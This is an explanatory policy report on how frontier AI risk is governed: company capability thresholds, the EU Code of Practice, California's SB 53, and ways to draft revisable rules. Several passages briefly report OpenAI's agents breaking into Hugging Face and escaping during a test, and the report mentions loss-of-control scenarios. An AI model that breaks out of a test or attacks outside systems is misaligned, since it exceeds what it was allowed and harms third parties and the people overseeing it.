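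OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept a more direct link between abilities and safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 revision used two levels, high and critical. A model at the high level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the critical level needs them during development too. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one.

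### What Europe and California made compulsory

According to GovAI, these voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In Europe, the details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers of models with systemic risk can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

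A developer that follows the code's safety chapter defines its own *risk tiers*, based mainly on measurable capabilities. At least one must be a tier its model has not reached. The developer must describe the safeguards each tier would require and leave a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment.

The code also requires the developer to estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier that its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or forecasts made jointly with other companies. The developer must state its assumptions and uncertainties.

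Companies that sign must therefore forecast, but the AI Act itself doesn't require it, and a company can try to show compliance in another way. A wrong forecast does much less damage here than under a rule with a fixed starting date, because a company that expects to reach a tier in 2029 but reaches it in 2027 still needs the safeguards in 2027. The forecast matters for preparation, since officials can compare the expected date with the time needed to build the safeguards.

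SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires no such estimate. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, how they choose safeguards, and how they use outside evaluators. They must follow it, review it every year, and publish their reasons within 30 days of a material change. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

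| Question | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the thresholds? | The developer | The developer |
| Must it estimate when it will pass the next one? | Yes | No |
| Must it leave a safety margin? | Yes | Not expressly |
| Can it change its framework? | Yes, and it must inform the AI Office | Yes, with published reasons |

Neither set of rules specifies the level at which an ability becomes dangerous. A company with a vague or lenient threshold could therefore meet much of California's law by describing that threshold accurately. European officials have more room to object, because they can ask whether a developer's framework is adequate under the Act.

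### Anthropic's biological thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers models that significantly help people with a basic technical education to make known weapons. The higher one, CB-2, covers models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

In 2025 Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without being sure that the model had reached the threshold that required them. It made a similar choice with Mythos 5 in 2026. In the system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2, and described the second judgment as much less clear than before. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic still added protections for both thresholds. For the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again judged that the model fell short of CB-2,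 "with some uncertainty".

These decisions were cautious, which is the purpose of a margin. But the policy did not state the margin, so outsiders couldn't have known in advance when the safeguards would begin, or objected if Anthropic had waited. Intermediate warning levels would make this caution a rule that outsiders can check.

The evidence for CB-2 is also hard to turn into a score. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* found that the decision on Mythos 5.1 depended mostly on exercises in which people worked with the model and judged the help it gave. The model failed to give good strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated advice. Such exercises come closer to the real danger than a multiple-choice test, but they need scarce experts and are difficult to repeat for every new model.

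Safeguards may be off even when a developer has correctly decided that a test result requires them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic left its bioweapon filters off for eleven months on exchanges with contractors. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report, where it also downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February.

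### A threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be met in either of two ways, one of which is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. One relevant test, CoBench, asks a model to find the causes of problems that arose inside the company. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic thinks a model scoring 85% could fully substitute for its research staff. Anthropic's best internal model had scored 62.8% by the August report.

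The second condition is that AI makes two years of progress in one. Anthropic compares progress with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means 81-fold growth in a year. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the change, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

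If yearly growth rises from ninefold to 81-fold, every margin lasts half as long. A model would use up a sixfold buffer in about five months instead of ten. If the company keeps the same testing schedule, its model can then pass a dangerous level before the next test, which is a good reason to treat acceleration as an early warning.

Anthropic had trouble defining this threshold. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the older version, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy. In April it clarified that it meant twice the progress, not twice the researcher productivity, since doubling productivity might not double progress. In July it added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

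In November Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces this change through the company's filings for its stock market listing. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened in the past. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

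One day earlier, Anthropic had published a system card saying that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the second condition concerns the pace across successive models, and the policy lets Anthropic "observe or expect" the doubling.

Test scores show a steeper trend only after a company has finished the research behind the tested models and probably started on the next ones. A trigger based on what the company expects can start its duties earlier. Anthropic used such a trigger against its own short-term interest, in a document that investors read closely.

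But a trigger based on an expectation also brings back the forecast that triggers were supposed to avoid. Two honest experts can look at the same data and disagree about whether the company has met the condition, whereas a test score exists even if the company disputes what the test measures. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July, although METR found an earlier crossing plausible. The November filing does not identify the future models, the expected speed or the date. The evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment of its pace also included forecasts for future models.

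An expected doubling might not happen. To judge such a decision later, outsiders would need to know which measure Anthropic expected to rise, by how much and by when. Anthropic could give that information to a regulator or an outside reviewer if publishing it would help competitors.

It is also unclear what the decision obliges Anthropic to do. Its plans for this threshold include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and systematic checks of its models' behaviour, none of which requires a pause. The policy also requires outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports that cover "highly capable" models, but it defines such models as those that cross the research threshold. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 has not crossed it. On a literal reading, the company could meet the threshold while having no model that triggers the review. Anthropic told investors that it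 was still evaluating the implications and would report more.

### Abilities missing from the list

A trigger can't respond to an ability that nobody named. A list can also include the right danger but describe it wrongly. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an influenza pandemic, which topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for a disease that people without symptoms could spread. Similarly, hacking was already on OpenAI's list before the Hugging Face break-in, but the July tests were not designed for hundreds of agents working together.

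A company can also remove an ability from its list. OpenAI's 2023 framework covered persuasion and barred the release of any model that remained at the high level after safeguards. OpenAI's models had already reached the medium level. In April 2025 the company dropped the category and said it would handle persuasion through its rules for users and for model behaviour. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The two companies had access to much of the same public research, so the difference probably reflects judgment about what belongs in a framework more than any change in what models could do.

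One partial solution is to add a broad warning threshold to the list of specific dangers. Anthropic's AI research threshold is an example, because faster AI research could bring on many dangers at once, including ones nobody has listed. A broad threshold doesn't identify which dangers to prepare for, though, so it can't replace the list.

### Tests that give only a lower bound

A low score may only mean that the testers missed an ability, and even a high score can leave the upper limit unknown. Before the release of Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic. Earlier, in May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February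 report that the risk from automated research was very low. It found the company's evidence inadequate, however, and relied instead on later test results and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

Under a simple trigger, safeguards begin when a test shows the dangerous ability. A rule-maker can instead require the developer to show that its model is safely below the threshold, so that an inconclusive test leads to safeguards. Anthropic's decisions about biological risk came close to this in practice. This approach will produce more false alarms, and their number will grow as models become too capable for the available tests. A false alarm does fairly little harm if it triggers a filter on biological questions, but it could do a great deal if it stops a release altogether.

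### Companies that write their own thresholds

Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change a threshold, or find a way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to add safeguards to a model that is obviously risky but technically falls short of the threshold. He thinks recent decisions have mostly been good, but he objects that a commitment loses its value if a company reconsiders it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

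Some revisions are necessary. The first wording of the 2026 research threshold was ambiguous, as readers had pointed out. But the timing of a revision can still look bad. Anthropic revised CB-2 on 26 May, two weeks before METR published its evaluation of Mythos 5. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the danger it had in mind. Mowshowitz worries that it leaves out routes to a new weapon other than replacing scarce experts.

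The research threshold is evidence against the most cynical view. Anthropic narrowed it in July and still declared four months later that it had met the threshold. But by then the company had withdrawn its general promise to pause, so the declaration committed it to less than it would have a year earlier. Anyone who checks only whether the threshold moved would miss that Anthropic had weakened the duty attached to it.

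Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments should harmonise, verify and enforce these commitments, because published thresholds differ substantially between developers and nobody can reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. SB 53 makes changes to the commitments visible, and the European code lets officials question those changes. A government that wanted more would have to set some thresholds itself. Like the companies, it would then have to choose a test that remains useful as models improve.

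## Rules built to be revised

Lawmakers can avoid writing models' current abilities or test scores into a law by stating a general goal, or by letting someone correct the details later. The table lists six ways to do this.

| Technique | Example | Has anyone used it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty of care | California's SB 1047: take reasonable care to avoid critical harm | No, the governor vetoed it | Companies learn late what the duty requires |
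| Technology-neutral wording | EU AI Act, Article 51(1): "high impact capabilities" | Yes, together with a compute threshold | Hard to apply without a number |
| Power to change details | AI Act, Articles 7 and 51(3) | No known change | Officials may never get round to it |
| Scheduled review | AI Act, Article 112(1) | Once, in May 2026 | The evidence can be old when the review appears |
| Expiry date | AI Act, Article 97: five-year limit on the Commission's power to change details | Not yet reached | A useful power or rule can lapse |
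| Duties on companies | California's SB 53: heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Yes, since January 2026 | Small developers escape |

### General principles and duties of care

A rule specifies what a developer must do, such as testing models for dangerous abilities under a particular protocol. A principle states only the goal, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) advise governments to start mostly with principles, have regulators and outside experts closely monitor how developers follow them, and urgently build regulators' expertise. More detailed rules can follow as safety practices mature.

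This advice assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, and that many safety practices are new. It also assumes that developers are best placed to improve those practices, although their interests differ from the public's. Regulators are assumed to know too little to write detailed rules but enough to judge whether a company's practices are adequate, and large developers are assumed to be able to cope with some legal uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions may prefer more rules.

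The most doubtful assumption is that regulators can judge companies' safeguards. An official who can't specify good safeguards against hacking may not recognise bad ones either. Judging safeguards is still somewhat easier than drafting them, because the official can compare what several companies do.

Older legal scholarship treats the choice between detailed rules and vague standards as partly a matter of cost. Louis Kaplow argued in a 1992 article, which Schuett and colleagues draw on, that a detailed rule costs more to write, while a vague standard costs more each time someone has to work out what it means. Suppose a detailed rule costs $10 million to write, and a vague standard costs each company an extra $500,000 a year in legal and expert advice. With ten companies, the detailed rule takes two years to pay for itself, so if new technology makes it obsolete after one year, the vague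 standard would have been cheaper. With a thousand companies, the detailed rule pays for itself within eight days.

Few companies make the most advanced models, which is a reason to govern those models by principles. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of such companies in the United States at five to ten. There is more reason to use detailed rules for common products such as recruitment software.

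SB 1047 contained the clearest American example of a general duty. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Its successor, SB 53, mentions "due care" only in the legislature's introductory findings, which create no duty.

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group ARI complains that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It wants enforceable rules because each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. Schuett and colleagues had assumed that developers' interests would diverge from the public's, and relied on close oversight to address this. Without that oversight, a principle gives developers a great deal of freedom.

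### Wording that names no technology

The AI Act defines "high impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models of the day. This standard rises as models improve, and it would still work if developers abandoned today's methods. But a company can't easily tell whether its own model meets the standard, so the drafters added the compute threshold.

A relative definition also has a gap. Suppose a model can help a novice make a pathogen, and a year later much stronger models appear. The older model is no longer among the most advanced, but it is just as dangerous as before.

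Neutral wording removes assumptions about how a system works, but others can remain, such as the 2021 proposal's idea that every system has an intended purpose.

Broad wording can also cover too much. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI decision with a material effect on someone's access to a job, a loan or other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a firm might have needed these documents just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's software decides who sees the ad.

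### Who can change the details

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission can change the compute threshold and add other benchmarks and indicators. As of late July 2026, it had not changed the threshold.

Article 7 gives the Commission a similar power over the list of high-risk uses. It can add a use that falls within one of the eight areas already in the law, such as employment or border control, and is at least as risky as the uses on the list. It can remove a use that no longer poses a high risk, provided that people don't lose protection overall. Adding a ninth area or a new ban would require new legislation.

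These limits affect unexpected products. One EU government asked whether chatbots that offer self-help therapy should count as high-risk. The European Commission replied in its *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) that most of these chatbots don't fit any use on the high-risk list, and that it would collect more evidence before considering a change.

The 2026 amendment to the Act shows that lawmakers can set the Commission a deadline, but they have set none for revising the compute threshold. A provision reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires the Commission to adopt certain delegated acts by 2 August 2027. These concern AI in regulated products, where other EU laws may already give equivalent protection.

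In California, by contrast, only the legislature can change SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and its developers, although earlier drafts would have let the attorney general do so, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions. The first recommendations are due on 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists none as filed.

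The European Commission can therefore act, but no deadline requires it to. The Californian department has a deadline, though it can only advise the legislature. The Reason Foundation argues in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that the law's compute threshold will need repeated updates as algorithms improve, so the legislature can't safely ignore the department's advice for long.

Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to be able to replace the measure a rule uses as well as the number it sets. They describe four kinds of measure, based on the developer, the cost of the model, its test results or its effect on the public. Some of these become available too late for certain duties. For example, a company learns how many users a model has only after release. If a law uses that number to decide who must choose training data carefully, the duty begins after the developer has chosen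 the data.

### The first scheduled review

The AI Act took effect on 1 August 2024. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must check once a year whether to change the Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses. It published its first review on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act took effect.

Officials consulted national governments, received 547 responses from companies and others, and examined 3,791 reported AI incidents. Almost half of the incidents were outside the Act or covered well enough by other EU laws. The incident data ended on 31 May 2025, nearly a year before publication. If models' time horizons doubled every seven months, they more than tripled over that period.

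The Commission recommended no change to the high-risk list. Most of the governments that replied thought it was too early, since the high-risk duties hadn't started and officials hadn't finished the guidelines that explain them. Waiting is reasonable if the purpose is to find out how well the rules work, but a reviewer can check whether models have gained a new ability before the rules start.

One government suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or spread malware. The Commission thought existing laws seemed to cover the danger and put the idea on a list for monitoring. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The ban would probably not have applied, because OpenAI never intended its agents to attack anyone, but the episode shows how quickly a monitored risk can become urgent.

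The review did identify a possible gap in the law on AI-made sexual images, but by then lawmakers were already closing it. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the Commission's original amendment had contained nothing on the subject, but the Council had proposed a ban in March 2026 and Parliament had its own version. The only new ban therefore came from ordinary legislation that happened to be under way.

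### Expiry dates and experiments

A law with an expiry date, or sunset clause, ends unless the legislature renews it. If politicians can't agree, the rule lapses instead of staying in force as it would under an ordinary law. In 1994 the United States banned certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years. Congress didn't renew the ban, so it ended in 2004 without Congress having to decide that the weapons had become safer.

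The AI Act has no expiry date, but the Commission's power to change its details does. Article 97 grants that power for five years and renews it automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. The yearly reviews last only as long as the power does. If it lapsed, the old rules would stay in force without this means of revising them, whereas a sunset clause is usually meant to stop old rules from staying in force by default.

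A legislature could put an expiry date on a numerical threshold instead of a duty. For example, a compute threshold could lapse after two years unless officials confirm or replace it, while developers of the most advanced models keep their duties under the general definition. Officials would have to decide, but the public would still be protected if they missed the deadline. Companies would have less certainty if the threshold lapsed.

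Legislators can also test a rule through an experimental law, which applies to a limited group or for a limited time and ends with an evaluation. The AI Act has a version of this in its *regulatory sandboxes*, where companies develop and test systems under a regulator's supervision. Each EU country should have at least one by 2 August 2027, and the Commission expects them to reveal gaps in the law. Regulators will probably learn more from them about products that companies want help with than about dangers that nobody has thought of.

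### Duties on companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that build advanced AI, regardless of the features of their models. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They leave open what such developers should have to do.

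The main argument for regulating companies based on their spending is that companies change more slowly than models do. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics, but its training almost certainly used too little compute for SB 1047 to apply. A spending rule would have covered OpenAI and therefore everything it built. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that researchers are working on models that keep learning after release. Such a model would have no finished version for a regulator to measure.

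Some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a research secret, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Dozens of small models, each below the threshold, might work together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become risky overnight because of something the bank does, whereas a medicine usually doesn't become riskier after it leaves the factory.

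Bommasani and colleagues disagree with general thresholds based on company size. The Chinese developer DeepSeek showed that a small company can build an influential model, while a threshold based on staff or revenue could cover a huge firm that is only experimenting with AI. The $1 billion clause avoids covering such firms because it counts only spending on AI research. But it could still miss a small company with an influential model, especially since the cost of a given ability falls every year.

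When California's legislature passed SB 53, it acknowledged in its findings, reproduced in ETO Agora's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a revenue test that matters only for companies with a model above the threshold, so a rich developer whose models all stay below it has no duties under the law.

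### Planning without a forecast

Officials can also prepare for AI without deciding which forecast to believe. People face *deep uncertainty* when they can't agree on how likely the possible futures are. Planners then look for a response that works acceptably in many futures, rather than the best response to the most likely future, and they agree in advance on signs that should make them reconsider. According to Mengesha and colleagues, planners already use such methods for American defence and Dutch flood protection.

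The table below shows one version of the calculation, with invented numbers. Each number is the total cost of a response, including any harm it fails to prevent.

| Response | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Set up an incident-response team | 10 | 20 | 45 |
| License every large model | 35 | 30 | 30 |

The *regret* of a response in a given future is how much more it costs than the best response for that future. Doing nothing has a regret of 70 if progress accelerates, and licensing has a regret of 35 if progress slows. The response team's regret is never more than 15, so a cautious planner would choose it. The planner doesn't need probabilities for this, but still has to estimate the costs and decide which futures to include.

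In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) recommends that public bodies prepare for the same three futures and review their arrangements every three or six months. Xavier synthesized the proposal from other people's work and did not test it.

Mengesha and colleagues ran a small pilot in 2026. They collected 28 scenarios, as varied as possible, covering four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They then listed 65 actions a government might need to take, such as containing a model that is already in use. For each pair of scenario and action, a rater judges whether the action would help, whether a competent government could do it without preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. The rater also scores how effective the action would be and how much it would harm others.

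The same ratings can serve governments with different priorities. In the pilot, mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most priorities. When the team counted only actions that could change the course of a crisis, containing a deployed model ranked first and mobilising institutions ranked almost last. All but one of the actions would usually have needed preparation before the crisis. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated actions, with no substitutes.

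The pilot's biggest limit is that the team rated only 13 of the 65 actions before running out of time. Each was rated at most twice, by team members instead of a panel of experts. The ranking could easily change once someone rates the other 52. The choice of scenarios also affects the results. Of the 15 scenarios that American emergency planners once used, 12 involved terrorism, so their list of needs leaned towards terrorism. The method also doesn't specify when a government should act, so it can't replace a trigger.

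For now, the pilot provides stronger evidence that the method is practical than that any particular action should be funded. It also identifies a weakness in current laws. Europe and California require companies to report serious incidents, but a report is of little use unless the agency that receives it can work out what happened and help contain the incident.

Incident reporting works well under deep uncertainty. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a law can require companies to report serious harm without listing every possible cause. They suggest starting with a narrow definition of an incident, so that important reports don't get lost among trivial ones, and widening it as officials learn.

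### One duty drafted four ways

The following comparison is an original exercise, not taken from any published source. Suppose a legislature wanted AI developers to assess how their systems could seriously harm outsiders and to put adequate safeguards in place. It could have decided who has this duty in any of these ways:

- **List of uses:** anyone who sells an AI system intended for recruitment, lending, policing or running a power grid.
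- **Compute line:** anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.
- **Capability trigger:** anyone whose model takes over at least ten of 50 simulated company networks in a test.
- **Duty of care:** anyone who develops or runs an AI system, who must take reasonable care to prevent serious harm to others.

Assume that the legislature passed each version in January 2022 and never changed it.

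| Draft | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Reasoning models, from September 2024 | Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of uses | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Compute line | Probably missed | Larger ones probably covered, small ones uncertain | Covered |
| Capability trigger | Not triggered | Triggered once a model passes the test | May start too late |
| Duty of care | Covered | Covered | Covered |

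The list of uses fails in all three cases because OpenAI sold ChatGPT and its reasoning models for no particular purpose and didn't intend its agents to attack anyone. A company that used ChatGPT to screen job applicants might have had duties, but OpenAI wouldn't have.

The compute threshold is probably too high to have covered ChatGPT in 2022. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 3×10²³ FLOP, about a thirtieth of the threshold. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute for the model behind ChatGPT. A lower threshold would have covered it, but by 2026 would also have covered many ordinary models.

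ChatGPT was a poor hacker, so it rightly would not have set off the trigger, but the trigger would also have missed every other kind of harm. The trigger works best for reasoning models, because it doesn't matter whether an ability comes from training or from longer thinking, as long as testers give the model enough time. Its serious flaw is that nobody knows a new model's score until someone tests it, and in the break-in, OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. The legislature would have needed to require safeguards for the test as well.

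The duty of care covers every case, but it doesn't necessarily prevent harm. In 2022 nobody could have told OpenAI what reasonable care for a chatbot involved. In the case of the break-in, a court might take years to decide whether the company had responded properly to the warning signs in May. The duty would work earlier only if a regulator could inspect the company before anything went wrong.

All three events involved abilities that came early or that nobody had planned for, which favours broad drafts. If a feared ability arrives late, the trigger requires little of companies beyond testing, while the compute line requires years of paperwork about a danger that doesn't exist yet. A legislature could also combine the drafts, applying the duty of care to everyone, using the compute line to decide who must report, and setting triggers for particular safeguards.

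### Legal uncertainty

The most common complaint about flexible law is that companies don't know what it requires. A large developer can hire lawyers to find out, but a start-up may give up or copy whatever the largest firms do.

Regulators usually deal with this by publishing detailed standards and treating anyone who follows them as compliant. The AI Act provides for this approach, but the European Parliamentary Research Service found that by October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any standards for general-purpose models. The Commission instead points developers to the code of practice, which doesn't give them the same legal protection.

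Developers can face more uncertainty without a law than with one. ARI claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of advanced models "based on unspecified criteria". ARI is promoting its own federal plan, but if its claim is right, officials can block a release and developers don't have even a general principle to argue from.

### Power for agencies and courts

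Flexible laws also move decisions from elected legislators to officials and judges. In the EU, Parliament or the Council can block the Commission's changes. American law is less settled, and LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses two relevant developments. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Under the *major questions doctrine*, an agency also needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic or political importance.

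An American agency that stretched an old definition to cover a new kind of AI could lose in court. Congress can reduce that risk by stating plainly that the agency may change the definition, and within what limits. A general duty of care avoids this problem but leaves the decision to judges, who rule on one dispute at a time.

### Capture by the industry

Companies can lobby whoever can revise a rule, and revisions can weaken it. Raising the EU's compute threshold, as France and Germany wanted, may well be right, but an official who gets that advice mainly from the companies a higher threshold would exempt should look for other evidence.

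The danger is greatest when the industry writes the rules. Lawfare reports that the American executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, which all developers of the most advanced models would have to join. It would write and enforce binding rules, and members could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would control it or that its rules would be stifling. The article argues that careful design can prevent both. With so few members, though, two or three companies could dominate, and the supervisor would need enough expertise to overrule them.

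### Regulators without staff

Revising rules takes staff, and the EU's AI Office already has too few people to pursue every case. The Commission's first yearly review was late. People who commented on a draft of the California report raised similar doubts about their own state's capacity, and some thought the government had so little expertise that new safeguards could do harm.

Collecting evidence is expensive too. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the American cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents, although they expect the benefits to be far greater. They also warn against letting companies decide whether a law covers them, because many concluded that an earlier New York law on AI didn't apply to them.

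A legislature that expects to have few officials could therefore choose techniques that take less of their time. A spending threshold probably needs fewer updates than a compute threshold, and a threshold that expires on a fixed date at least forces a decision. A general duty of care needs no updating, but without inspectors it will mostly apply after an accident.
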